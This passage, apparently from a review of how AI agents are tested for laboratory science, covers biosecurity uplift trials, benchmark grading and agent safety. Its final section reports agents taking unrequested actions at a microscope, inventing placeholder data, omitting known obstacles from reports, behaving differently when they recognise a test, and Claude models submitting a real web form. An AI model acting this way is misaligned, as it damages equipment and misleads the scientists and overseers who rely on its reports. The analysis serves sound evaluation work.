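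Even so, the contrast with the Active Site bench trial is probably real. If models had multiplied the odds of finishing at the bench by 4.16, the completion rate would have risen from 6.6 to about 23 percent. The trial was large enough to have a good chance of detecting that increase.

### Why models helped more at the computer

The usual explanation, that bench work depends on manual skill and visual judgement that text can't train, seems incomplete. The trial gives it some support, since both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, presumably because a video shows what a movement or a healthy dish of cells looks like. But models appeared to help most with cell culture, which experts expected to depend heavily on sterile technique and visual judgement. If those skills were the whole explanation, models should have helped least there. Models also made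 no visible difference to success at cloning, which requires a lot of planning at a computer before the bench work starts.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models to find out what went wrong in cloning. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right materials, and only 12 of them (21 percent) completed the task, which suggested that poor manual technique was the problem. However, many of the 56 had requested several alternatives, including wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones at the bench. By the reanalysis, only 29 people made their last attempt with materials and a method that could have worked, and the 12 successes are 41 percent of that group.

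The models often caused these mistakes by giving wrong advice on a question that could be answered without a laboratory. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan, and 41 percent had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who found a workable plan may also have been better at the bench. The counts cover only the model group, so they don't show whether people with a search engine made fewer planning mistakes. But they weaken the argument that bench work will remain a barrier however good the advice becomes.

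Another possible reason is how people used the models. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often did better than novices working with them. On LAB-Bench, for example, the best model alone scored 0.605, while the assisted novices scored 0.422. The novices either asked poor questions or replaced right answers with wrong ones. In the bench trial, 40 percent of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model spot a problem. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to see them as less useful, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

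People who used the models more heavily were not clearly more successful at cell culture. The estimate was 1.39 times the odds of success, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, which is too wide to show whether heavier use helped. Some people may also have used the models more because they were stuck.

Finally, a good answer brought people closer to finishing the task in the computer study than at the bench. About 80 percent of the assisted novices in the computer study got direct answers to key questions, which they could submit unchanged. At the bench, a person with a correct answer still has to carry out the step, and one contaminated dish can undo a week of correct work. One result from the computer study seems to fit this explanation. On a long, multi-part design task, novices with models scored 0.534 and those without scored 0.582, which is no real difference. But the task's length may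 not be the reason, because everyone received the most important paper in advance, which removed much of the searching that a model could have helped with.

Of these explanations, wrong advice has the most direct evidence, since the transcripts show models giving it. If it is the main obstacle, uplift at the bench should grow as models make fewer planning mistakes, whereas better models should make little difference if the main obstacle is manual skill.

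### Lessons from running the trial

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published five lessons from a researcher who helped run the trial:

1. **Trials are too slow for release schedules.** Companies have days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. METR suggests a separate series of trials, about two a year, to check whether the quicker benchmarks can be trusted.
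2. **Skilled staff are scarcer than money.** The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, but it took four people more than a year of dedicated work.
3. **Other risks will be harder to test.** Teams of experts are difficult to recruit, and success is difficult to define when the research is new. METR wants pilot studies with experts to begin now.
4. **Trials have their own weaknesses.** They measure the model and the participant's skill at using it together, and may underestimate what people could do after months of practice or with better tools.
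5. **Companies should build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them,** because safeguards take months to develop.

As METR acknowledges, the first lesson holds only if the company can still tighten the safeguards when a trial run after release finds a problem. It can do that if the model runs on its own servers, but not if anybody can download the weights.

The second lesson slightly understates the cost. METR notes that having the same participants use another model is cheap, but this doesn't fix the trial's main weakness, its small number of successes. Detecting a doubling would take about 500 participants, who would need far more bench space, supplies and supervision than the trial's 153 did.

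### Are novices the right people to test?

*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the trial tested the wrong group. It says that uplift for experts will come first and matters more for the most serious risks, so studies should recruit people who could realistically cause harm.

The objection also applies outside biosecurity. Most people who use a model as a research assistant are trained scientists, who can recognise a bad suggestion and ask a precise follow-up question. Hong and colleagues themselves suggest that novices lack the knowledge to do this, and that this may explain why others have reported successes when models worked with trained researchers. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), also notes that uplift may depend on how much the user already knows. Expertise could increase or reduce uplift, because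 experts can make better use of good advice but also need less of it. The Active Site result is therefore a better guide for a laboratory considering a model for new students than for one considering it for trained staff.

METR replies that the novice result was valuable in itself, because people had disagreed strongly about what novices could do even without a model. The forecasts support this. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's outcome. The median forecast was that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the model group would finish. The virologists among them, who know the work best, gave medians of 30 and 40 percent. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, were much closer with 8 and 16 percent, but they too expected models to help.

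That is a fair defence of having started with novices, but it doesn't answer the objection for future trials. METR doesn't claim it does, since its third lesson is to start piloting trials with experts. No randomized trial of experts working with a model at the bench appears to have been published yet.

### Newer models

The main models in the 153-person trial were OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4. GPT-5 arrived in the trial's last weeks, too late to help participants much. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a bench trial with newer models, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, from September 2026, still relies on the 153-person trial for its evidence on uplift in the laboratory.

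The closest thing to an update is the reanalysis from November 2026, in which Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes in the old conversations and cope better with badly written questions. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. That seems likely for cloning, where the bad advice did visible damage. But the reanalysis tested only written answers, and the first trial showed that good scores on written tests guarantee little at the bench.

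The forecasters expected less. After they learned the 2025 result, their median prediction was that 7 percent of the model group would finish in a repeat with 2026 models, rising to 11 percent by 2030. They made these predictions before the reanalysis came out. If they are right, a repeat of the same size would almost certainly find no significant difference again and would add little to what is known.

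Active Site intends to repeat the trial, and a different main outcome would make the repeat more informative. Suppose a model makes success 1.4 times as likely, as in the team's pooled estimate. If 6.6 percent of people succeed without a model, detecting that benefit takes about 1,300 people per group. If half succeed without one, it takes about 70. With an easier outcome, such as finishing one core task, an affordable trial could therefore detect a moderate benefit, though it would be weaker evidence about whether a beginner can finish the whole job. A third group using the 2025 models would also help. People have had more practice with models since then, so without that group, a larger benefit could be due to either better models or more skilled users.

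## How runs are scored and how much a score can tell

In the bench trial, scientists measured a coded sample to decide whether a participant had succeeded. Tests of agents usually leave more to the grader. A result such as 65 percent on AFMBench or 2.22 out of 4 on Q-DevBench depends on what the grader checked, how the testers averaged the runs, and sometimes whether the answer key was right.

### Checking the state, the number or the procedure

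For the roughness task, a grader can check the instrument's **final state**, for example whether the scan width is 100 nanometres and a new image file exists. A short program can do this, with little room for dispute about the result. But the final state doesn't show how the agent reached it. In one AFMBench run, the agent changed the cantilever as the user had asked, then lowered the tip and started a scan, which the user had not asked for. The cantilever setting was correct at the end, so a grader who checked only that setting would have passed the run. Mandal and colleagues failed it because they also read the log.

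A grader can instead compare the agent's number with a reference value and accept anything within a **tolerance**. In one Q-DevBench task, the agent has to find the distance between two magnetic sensors, and the expected answer is 315 ± 15 nanometres in one direction and 90 ± 15 in another. This kind of check doesn't test how the agent got the number. In the chromium oxide task, an agent could ignore its blurred scan, work out the step height of 0.454 nanometres from what it knows about the crystal, and still match the reference value.

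Automatic comparison can also reject a right answer because of its form. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, describe a problem about the tension in a rope around three balls. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the left side of this equation, and the answer key had the right side:

$$\frac{P}{3\sqrt{6}}=\frac{\sqrt{6}}{18}P$$

The two expressions are equal, but the scoring program gave the model zero.

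A **rubric** can give credit for the procedure as well as the answer, but it reflects what its writer expected to see. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a test of complete physics research projects, graded its own reference papers and reports. Many earned full marks, but at least two failed a blocking criterion, which the benchmark treats as essential. One original paper scored only 50 percent, while a report supplied for the same task scored 92 percent. The paper may not have covered everything the task asked for, but an agent that reproduced it would have got half marks.

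| Check | Can wrongly pass an agent that | Can wrongly fail an agent that |
|---|---|---|
| Final state | Runs the scan and reports a wrong roughness | Uses a different setting that works equally well |
| Number within a tolerance | Reports a remembered or lucky value | Gives the right value in another form |
| Rubric | Describes weak work convincingly | Uses a sound method that the writer didn't expect |

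Combining the checks covers some of these gaps. For the roughness task, a program could confirm that the scan exists, recalculate the roughness from the saved file and compare it with the agent's answer. A rubric would then be needed only for judgements such as whether the agent dealt with the tilt.

The counts of each error type also depend on the grading procedure. When an AFMBench run failed, Mandal and colleagues first checked whether the model had chosen the right agent, then whether it had chosen the right tool, and then whether the code was correct. A run that went to the wrong agent counts as an agent-selection error even if the code would have failed too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's many agent-selection errors may therefore hide some coding errors.

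### The model judge in Q-DevBench

Nobody could read all 1,850 runs of Q-DevBench closely, so Cai and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as the judge, in two stages:

1. A program goes through the record of the run, finds every tool call, reassembles the code from the notebook cells and collects the agent's final answer.
2. The program removes anything that identifies the agent and leaves out the agent's private reasoning.
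3. GPT-5.2 reviews the code and the timeline of the run, and writes a technical review.
4. In a separate step, GPT-5.2 applies the rubric and gives a score from 0 to 4. Its instructions put demonstrated method and correct numbers ahead of well-written explanations.

The team left out the reasoning because the three commercial platforms record it in different formats and because model judges tend to favour long, polished text. Leaving it out makes the comparison fairer but can hide evidence. For example, if an agent took its step height from memory, that may be clear only from its reasoning.

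Even with names removed, a judge may prefer work whose style resembles its own. The judge used an OpenAI model, as did five of the ten configurations. Claude Opus 4.6 still came first, so any such preference was not strong enough to put an OpenAI model on top, though it could have narrowed Claude's lead.

To check the judge, the team had GPT-5.4 regrade 207 runs, about 11 percent of the total. They chose the runs to cover every configuration, the main types of measurement and the whole range of scores.

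| Second judge's score compared with the first | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 163 | 79% |
| One point higher | 37 | 18% |
| One point lower | 6 | 3% |
| Two points higher | 1 | 0.5% |

Most of the disagreement was in one direction, with GPT-5.4 scoring the runs 0.16 points higher on average. This changed the scores more than the ranking. The same two configurations stayed at the top and the same two at the bottom, and none in the middle moved by more than one place. Cai and colleagues treat their scores as uncertain by about 0.2 points because of the choice of judge.

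The audit covered only the rubric stage. Both judges worked from the same technical reviews, so if a coding mistake was missing from a review, both were likely to miss it and agree. Both were also OpenAI models, so the audit can't rule out a shared preference for OpenAI's style. No human experts graded a sample for comparison; the team leaves that to future work. The 79 percent therefore measures how consistently two related models apply a rubric, and is weak evidence of how often a physicist would give the same score.

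### When the answer key is wrong

*TheoPhysEval* (2026), which tests agents on unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, scores them automatically on their final answers alone. With this kind of grading, a mistake in the reference answer can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong.

Ansari and colleagues looked for such mistakes in six physics benchmarks. Physicists examined questions in their own subfields and decided whether the model, the grader or the question was at fault. In three benchmarks drawn from public exercises and exams, they reviewed 152 apparent failures by GPT-5.6 Sol and attributed only four to the model.

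They then corrected the benchmarks and tested the models again. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark written by experts, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3 to 78.7 percent. But the team also cut the set from 202 questions to 116. The first score equals about 96 correct answers and the second about 91, so the score rose because the team removed questions. Removing questions is reasonable if they were faulty, but the audit for this benchmark covered only questions that the model had failed every time, so it could find right answers marked wrong but not the reverse.

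CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed-matter theory, gives better evidence because Ansari and colleagues kept 49 of its 50 questions and used the same grader before and after experts repaired 29 questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61 to 87.2 percent after the repairs. Some repairs may have made a question easier by stating a missing assumption, though Ansari and colleagues say they did not simplify the physics.

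A less laborious way to find wrong keys is to look for questions on which two models agree with each other and disagree with the key. The university-level benchmark *Physics* (2025) tried this with two Qwen models and found 168 such answers. It checked 157 of them by working out the solution independently, and confirmed only six errors in the key. The two models had usually made the same mistake.

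Ansari and colleagues found a much higher share of faulty questions partly because they used a much stronger model. Suppose 5 percent of the keys are wrong, and a wrong key always turns a right answer into a failure. If *a* is the agent's true success rate and *e* is the share of wrong keys, the share of apparent failures that are the key's fault is

$$\frac{ae}{(1-a)+ae}$$

A few wrong answer keys account for about 5 percent of the failures of an agent that is right half the time, and about half the failures of one that is right 95 percent of the time. Testers can leave these keys in place while agents are weak, but the keys account for a growing share of failures as agents improve.

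Laboratory tests have this problem too, since the reference answer often comes from one group's analysis of its own data. A second expert who solved each task without seeing the reference answer would expose many of the errors.

### Average success and success every time

GPT-4o made an error in 29 percent of its AFMBench runs and none in the other 71 percent. A laboratory that runs a measurement every day would also want to know how often GPT-4o completes three runs of the same task without an error. If each run has an independent 71 percent chance of being error-free, GPT-4o would do this 36 percent of the time (0.71 × 0.71 × 0.71). If it always completes 71 of the 100 tasks without an error and always makes an error on the other 29, it would do this 71 percent of the time.

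In general, if task *i* succeeds with probability *pᵢ* and its runs are independent, the expected share of *T* tasks that succeed in all *K* runs is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}p_i^{K}$$

For a given average, this share is lowest when all tasks are equally likely to succeed and highest when each task either always succeeds or always fails.

Many benchmarks report the average score and the share of tasks solved at least once, but neither measures consistency. On the corrected questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 78.7 percent over four attempts and solved 91.4 percent of the questions at least once. Given those two figures, it could have solved anywhere from 41 to 74 percent of the questions on all four attempts.

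CritPt, another physics benchmark in Ansari and colleagues' audit, does measure consistency, by counting a problem as solved only if the model gets it right in at least four of five attempts. According to The Decoder, scores fell sharply under this rule. Some fall is inevitable, since a model with an even chance on a problem meets the rule only 19 percent of the time. Grading may also contribute, since a grader that rejects some right answers would make a model look less consistent than it is. GPT-5.6 Sol's published average on CritPt's 70 problems was 32.3 percent, but it averaged 82.6 percent on 56 of them, with the wording unchanged, when Ansari and colleagues graded it against their own solutions. They attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation, though they had no access to the original judgements on individual problems.

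### What AFMBench's 65 percent means

Mandal and colleagues define success in two ways in the AFMBench article. In the section on errors, a task is successful only if all three trials are. In the methods section, the success rate is the average score over three trials, with half a point for a partly correct run.

The published figures fit the second definition. The benchmark has ten calculation-only tasks, so if a task counted only when all three trials succeeded, the score for that group would be a multiple of 10 percent. GPT-4o scored 56.7 percent on them, which is 17 points from 30 runs. On the 50 documentation tasks, it scored 88.3 percent, or 132.5 points from 150 runs, and the half point can only come from partial credit.

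The same arithmetic shows how many runs were fully correct. A score of 65 percent over 300 runs is 195 points. An error rate of 29 percent means 87 failed runs, which leaves 213. If *f* of these were fully correct and *h* were partly correct, then

$$f+h=213,\qquad f+\tfrac{1}{2}h=195$$

so *f* is 177 and *h* is 36. Allowing for rounding, GPT-4o completed about 59 percent of the runs in full. The expected share of tasks it would complete in full three times running is between 21 percent, if all tasks are equally difficult, and 59 percent, if each task always has the same outcome.

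The true share of tasks that succeeded three times is probably well above 21 percent, because the tasks vary widely in difficulty, from setting one value to counting squares in an image. The team also set the models' temperature to zero, which makes them choose the most likely next piece of text, so they tend to produce similar replies each time. The logs are public, so anybody could count these tasks.

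### A preprint and an article with different scores

Mandal and colleagues first published results for GPT-4o in a preprint in January 2025. By the time the journal article appeared in October, every one of these figures was worse:

| GPT-4o's result | January preprint | Journal article |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 92% | 88.3% |
| Analysis | 71% | 33.3% |
| Calculation | 70% | 56.7% |
| Documentation and analysis | 80% | 23.3% |
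| Documentation and calculation | 60% | 36.7% |
| Error rate | 20% | 29% |

The change in scoring can't explain the drop. In the preprint, Mandal and colleagues counted partly correct answers as wrong, so giving those answers half points later should have raised the scores. They also added repeated trials, which they don't mention in the preprint. A single run of each task is more affected by luck, but luck would not usually favour all five groups of tasks.

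Both papers used the same dated version of GPT-3.5, but its score on calculation fell from 40 to 3.3 percent. Something other than the model probably changed, such as the harness, the instructions or how strictly the researchers judged the answers. GPT-4o's scores may also have fallen partly because a new version was worse at these tasks.

The preprint used GPT-4o's 80 percent score on combined tasks as evidence that the model could integrate different kinds of laboratory work. The later figure of 23.3 percent doesn't support that claim. Anyone who cites an AFMBench score should therefore also give the version.

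### Why more runs can't replace more tasks

Repeating each task shows how consistent an agent is, but does much less to show how it would do on other tasks of the same kind. If a test has *T* tasks and *K* runs of each, the variance of the average score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s})=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{T}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{TK}$$

Here *σ_b²* is the between-task variance, which measures how much an agent's expected score differs from one task to another, and *σ_w²* is the within-task variance, which measures how much its score differs between runs of the same task. More runs of the same tasks reduce only the second term, because the agent has still tried only *T* tasks.

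Claude Opus 4.6 scored 2.22 on Q-DevBench's 37 tasks, with a standard error of 0.14. (The standard error is the square root of the variance above.) Cai and colleagues don't give the two variances separately, but suppose that repeated runs of a task typically differ from their average by 0.6 points. The between-task variance is then about 0.65, and the formula gives these results:

| Tasks | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error |
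|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 5 | 185 | 0.140 |
| 37 | 50 | 1,850 | 0.134 |
| 370 | 5 | 1,850 | 0.044 |

Running the same tasks ten times as often would barely reduce the standard error, but spreading those runs over ten times as many tasks would cut it by more than two thirds. Treating the 185 runs as separate tasks would give a standard error of about 0.07, half the real value. Cai and colleagues avoid this mistake by averaging the five runs of each task before calculating the error.

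GPT-5.3-Codex came second with 2.19 ± 0.11, only 0.03 points behind. If the two scores were unrelated, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{0.14^2+0.11^2}\approx 0.18$$

Both agents did the same tasks, and a hard task probably lowered both scores, so comparing the agents task by task should be more precise. If their task scores have a correlation of 0.7, the standard error falls to 0.10, which is still more than three times the gap. A test would then need over 3,000 tasks to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of 0.03. Switching to the second judge moved the average score by about five times that difference.

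The larger differences are more dependable. After allowing for the number of comparisons, Cai and colleagues found reliable differences in 17 of the 45 possible pairs of configurations, mostly between the strongest and the weakest.

The 37 tasks are ones that a few groups of physicists had data for and chose to contribute. The standard error also assumes that they are a random sample of the work a laboratory wants done, and neither the formula nor extra runs can correct for how they were chosen.

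### Models tested together with their harnesses

Even a difference too large to be explained by chance may not be due to the model. Q-DevBench's three platforms differed in their limits as well as their harnesses. Most Claude runs had to stop after 200 turns, while the OpenAI and Google harnesses had no such limit. The time limit was an hour in some batches and longer in later ones. Comparisons within one platform are more informative. Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 both ran in Claude Code, so the gap of 0.70 points between them is probably due mainly to the models.

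All the models in AFMBench ran in the same harness, but a harness can suit one model better than another. The January preprint covers only GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, so AILA already worked with OpenAI's models when the team published results for Claude. Instructions that happened to suit GPT-4o may have contributed to Claude's errors in choosing an agent.

The remedy is to run each model in at least two harnesses, with the same tasks and limits. If the ranking stays the same, the harness is unlikely to be the cause of the ranking. Cai and colleagues list a repeat with a single harness as future work. That would make the comparison fairer but would not show whether the harness favours one of the models.

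### Tasks that models may have seen

If a task or its answer was in a model's training data, the model may score well on it without being able to do similar work. Ansari and colleagues warn that this could affect benchmarks built from public exercises. The best models scored 85 to 95 percent on corrected versions of these benchmarks and 55 to 88 percent on corrected benchmarks that experts wrote from scratch. Prior exposure might explain part of that gap, but the expert-written questions are also harder.

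In a laboratory test, an agent may already know the finding even if it has never seen the task. If agents do better on Q-DevBench's 20 tasks with public data than on the 17 with private measurements, that would suggest, but not prove, that they are recalling findings, since the public tasks may be easier. Altering the data is a stronger check. If testers stretched the heights in the chromium oxide file so that each step measured 0.60 nanometres, an agent that still reported 0.454 would be relying on memory.

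Outsiders can recount AFMBench's results because its tasks and logs are public. But those files have been online since January 2025, so a model trained after that date may have learned from them, including from the successful runs. Q-DevBench may have the same problem, because Cai and colleagues plan to release its instructions, rubrics, reference answers and data. Testing future models may therefore require new tasks or ones that the testers have kept private.

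### Missing and weak human baselines

Neither AFMBench nor Q-DevBench reports how well a person does on its tasks. The agents averaged 1.89 out of 4 on Q-DevBench, which would not be far behind physicists if they averaged 2.5 on the same notebook in the same time, but the gap would be very large if they averaged 3.8. The descriptions attached to the scores, such as "partial credit" for 2, can't replace a measured human score, because nobody has checked how strictly the judge grades human work.

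Some studies compare models with people, but not always in a way that is fair to the people. In the computer-based biology study, the experts had far less time than the novices who used models. TasteVal's human baseline is stronger, but it averaged only three experts per task, and the best human attempt might have been much better with a few more.

For Q-DevBench, a good baseline would have several physicists do the tasks through the same interface and with the same limits, and the judge would grade their work without knowing that people had done it. At two hours per task, each physicist would need about 74 hours for the full set, so it would be more practical to divide the tasks among them. An easier first step would be to grade the original scientists' own analyses, as *FrontierPhysics* did. That would at least show whether the work behind each task earns a 4 under its rubric.

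## Unrequested actions, invented data and degrees of autonomy

A success rate counts the runs in which an agent finished its task. It leaves out anything else the agent did, including what it did when it couldn't finish. Suppose two agents each complete the roughness task nine times in ten. In the tenth run, one reports that the scan failed, while the other invents plausible height data and calculates the roughness from it. Both score 90 percent, but the second shouldn't be left to run a microscope unsupervised. A run also counts as a success if the agent measures the roughness correctly and then, without being asked, changes the gains for the next user.

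### Sleepwalking at the microscope

The main example of what Mandal and colleagues call "sleepwalking" is a run in which GPT-4o was supposed to change only the cantilever but also moved the tip, at some risk of damage. In another run, it was supposed to take an image and calculate the friction, but it again did more.

GPT-4o made errors in following instructions in 5.7 percent of its 300 runs, or about 17 runs. Mandal and colleagues call the cantilever case "one of the four recorded errors", which doesn't match that count. They probably mean one of their four types of error (code, choice of agent, choice of tool, and instructions), because GPT-4o's rates for these four add up to its total of 29 percent.

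A rate of 5.7 percent is high for an agent in daily use. If runs are independent and resemble the benchmark's tasks, the chance of at least one such error in 20 runs is

$$1-(1-0.057)^{20}\approx 0.69$$

The 5.7 percent figure could overstate unrequested actions, because the category may include other misreadings of a request, or understate them, because a run with faulty code counts as a code error even if the agent also did something extra. About 77 percent of GPT-4o's runs had none of the other three types of error, and about 7 percent of those broke instructions. GPT-3.5 broke instructions in 7 percent of all its runs, which Mandal and colleagues take as a sign that it understood requests well. But that rate is low mainly because about 60 percent of its runs had one of the other errors. Of the remaining runs, 17 percent broke instructions.

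Mandal and colleagues present sleepwalking as a previously undocumented phenomenon in autonomous experimental systems. Whether it differs from an ordinary failure to follow instructions depends on its cause. They suggest that the agent may act from memory instead of from the request, but elsewhere they apply the term to any working code that does more than the user required, whatever the cause.

The cantilever case fits the memory explanation, because a model that had learned the usual order of a microscope session might continue past the first step. But AILA's agent also has instructions to adapt code fragments from the documentation. If its search returned a fragment for lowering the tip alongside the one for changing the cantilever, the agent may have run both. Or it may have inferred that people who change a cantilever want to use it.

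Testers could separate these explanations with an invented instrument whose steps come in an unusual order. If the agent's extra steps still followed the order of a real microscope, memory would be the likely cause. If the extra steps disappeared when the search returned only one fragment, the harness would be the cause. Without such a test, there is no good reason to treat sleepwalking as more than one form of failing to follow instructions. It is still worth counting separately, because adding a step can break something, whereas omitting one usually wastes a run.

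### Withholding the manual

To make AILA safer, Mandal and colleagues divided the microscope's operations into two groups. General operations include choosing the scan area, adjusting the imaging settings and controlling the tip. Critical operations include factory calibration and laser alignment, where a small coding error could seriously damage the instrument. AILA can search only the documentation for general operations, and trained people carry out the critical ones. AILA may write new code to analyse images, but it may not install software or change the computer's settings.

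The article describes one check of these safeguards, in which a user asked AILA to install Python libraries and it failed to do so, as intended. This tested the ban on installing software but not the withholding of documentation. To test that, a user could ask AILA to align the laser and see whether the model wrote the command anyway. The functions still work when their pages are removed from the manual, so a model that had learned the command in training could still try it, and only a block in the microscope's software would stop it.

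The division also doesn't prevent what happened in the cantilever case. No scan is possible without controlling the tip, so the team had deliberately left the tip commands available as general operations, and the agent used them. The movement was wrong only because nobody had asked for it. A harness could prevent such movements by granting permissions for each task, so that a request to change the cantilever unlocks only the cantilever commands. Zhu and Cai put permissions of this kind on their research agenda. Such permissions would work well for narrow requests, but an open-ended request such as "find out why this surface is rough" would unlock nearly every command.

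Written prohibitions have gaps too. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude models ran commands on a server through a software flaw and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. The company describes the real-world impact as minimal. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions in the form case banned logins, purchases and destructive submissions but not forms in general. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations while it checks its monitoring. A laboratory that tests an agent on a simulated instrument should likewise keep the agent disconnected from any real one, because no list of forbidden actions will be complete.

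### Invented data and early quitting

When agents can't finish a task, some stop and others make up the missing results. *BixBench3* (Koch, 2026) reports both behaviors on a benchmark by the research company Edison Scientific. Each of the 20 tasks comes from a published study in computational biology. The agent receives the study's raw data, a research objective and a general plan of the methods, and must produce 4 to 14 result files, such as a table of genes that are more active in one group of samples than in another. A program compares each file with the published version, and the score is the share of files that the agent reproduced faithfully.

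These tasks are long, with an average of 67 gigabytes of raw data. An average run took 6.8 hours and cost $43, and the largest ran for 24 hours and cost $525. Thirteen models scored between 0 and 0.48, with GPT-5.6 Sol scoring highest. Newer models have improved on that only slightly, and the best score on the leaderboard for Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* (2026) is now 0.523, by Gemini 4 Argon.

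To find out why runs failed, Edison used a language model to read each run's report, record, grades and output files and attach up to ten labels from a fixed list. One label, "synthetic or placeholder outputs", marked runs that gave made-up values in place of results. Koch reports that this label was more common among low-scoring runs but gives no count, so the rate of invented data is unknown. Runs in the lowest-scoring quarter ended too early about twice as often as runs overall and got stuck repeating a failed step 2.2 times as often. Of the 65 runs in the top quarter, one ended too early and none got stuck.

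The judge had the grades before it attached the labels, so it may have searched harder for faults in failed runs, which could explain some of the link between labels and low scores. The label for invented data also isn't evidence on its own that an agent tried to deceive anyone, because it covers some innocent behaviour. For example, a programmer waiting for a scan might create a fake grid of heights to check that the roughness code works. This is normal practice, and it becomes a problem only if the fake grid ends up among the results without being marked as fake.

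Invented data is much worse for a laboratory than an agent quitting early. If an agent quits, the gap is obvious and the laboratory has to repeat the run, but an invented roughness value can get into a paper. BixBench3 gives zero for a missing file and for an invented one that doesn't match the published file. A laboratory measuring a new sample has no published file for comparison, but it can still recalculate the answer from the instrument's own data if the harness keeps a copy that the agent can't change. A test could also deduct points for undeclared invented data and give some credit to an agent that reports failure honestly.

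Agents can also mislead by leaving things out. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the models in November, found that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when they reported on their work (cited in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). In a laboratory, such a report might give the roughness correctly but not mention that half the scan was unusable. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so it may behave better in tests than in real work.

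### A log of who did what

People often call a laboratory autonomous without specifying what humans still did there. Zhu and Cai separate three questions that the word combines: what an agent may do without permission, how long its goals and permissions last, and how directly its actions affect the world outside the computer. They also warn against treating every human intervention as proof that the system cannot act for itself, or a takeover button as proof that somebody is in control.

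A log of what people did helps to avoid both. For each experiment, testers would record who chose the goal, who built the apparatus, who set the limits, who approved actions and who corrected errors. They would also count the interventions, meaning anything a person does during a run that changes what the agent knows, what it may do or the state of the apparatus. The log should describe each intervention, because refilling a bottle on schedule is a different kind of help from telling the agent that a motor has jammed.

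An average number of interventions can mislead. Twenty interventions in ten runs may mean two in every run, so that somebody always has to be there, or twenty in one bad run and none in the other nine. Testers should therefore also report the share of runs that succeeded without any help:

$$A=\frac{\text{successful runs with no intervention}}{\text{all runs}}$$

If an agent succeeds in eight of ten runs but needs help in five of those eight, its success rate is 80 percent and *A* is 30 percent.

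The log for the diamond experiment by Mansouri and colleagues, in which agents discovered and tested a calibration rule, would look like this:

| Entry | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Goal | Agents, within a brief that people wrote |
| Apparatus | People |
| Limits | People, who gave the safety agent preset operating limits |
| Approval | The principal investigator agent judged the science, and the safety agent cleared the experiment |
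| Correcting errors | Agents, who traced the drifting signal and changed the measurements |
| Interventions | No scientific instructions, but somebody switched on the lights during a run |

The agents chose the question, but the brief limited them to a small part of the field. The question had to be mathematically substantial, belong to machine learning or information science, and depend on physics in an essential way. This excluded much of what a physicist might want to learn from a diamond.

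The lights are a borderline case. Nobody meant to intervene, but the signal jumped at that moment, so a log of only deliberate help would have missed a possible cause. Because Mansouri and colleagues report a single investigation, the log can show how the work was divided but can't give a useful value for *A*.

AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, uses agents to turn plain-language requests into molecular biology experiments. Turner (2026) reports in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people built and configured the laboratory, prepared and replenished its supplies, helped with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. Turner adds that the person requesting an experiment may contribute no expertise, but the system still depends on other people's. A log of human involvement therefore has to include everyone who works there, because a log of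 only the user's contributions would make AutoDNA look almost independent.

### A simulated laboratory without steering

In an exploratory evaluation that OpenAI included in the GPT-6.2 system card, Sequitur Research tested how much of a simulated wet-lab project GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out with no further guidance once a run had started. According to the description Turner quotes, the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a two-stage check of its first findings, work that would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to plan the experiment, operate instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data.

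The simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility with several resources that the model could use as support, so working there is not the same as working without help. Good facilities can make up for an agent's weaknesses, as a helpful colleague can. The log should therefore list each resource separately and record how many times the model used it. Repeating the test with one resource removed at a time would show which ones the model depends on.

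Turner's quotations describe the design of the test but not how far the model got. OpenAI has not yet set a threshold for concern about the results.

### Human approval and throughput

AILA acts without human approval. Mandal and colleagues considered requiring approval for risky actions, which they accept could make the system more robust and improve its performance. They decided against it because the agent would then work only as fast as people could respond. InstrMCP lets the laboratory choose a permission level, from read-only access to automatic approval.

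A laboratory can estimate whether approval is worth the delay. If the only cost is time, approval pays off when

$$h\,d\,C > n\,t$$

Here *h* is the chance that a run contains a damaging action, *d* is the share of those actions that the reviewer catches, and *C* is the time the laboratory loses to an action that nobody catches. A run has *n* approvals, and each takes time *t*.

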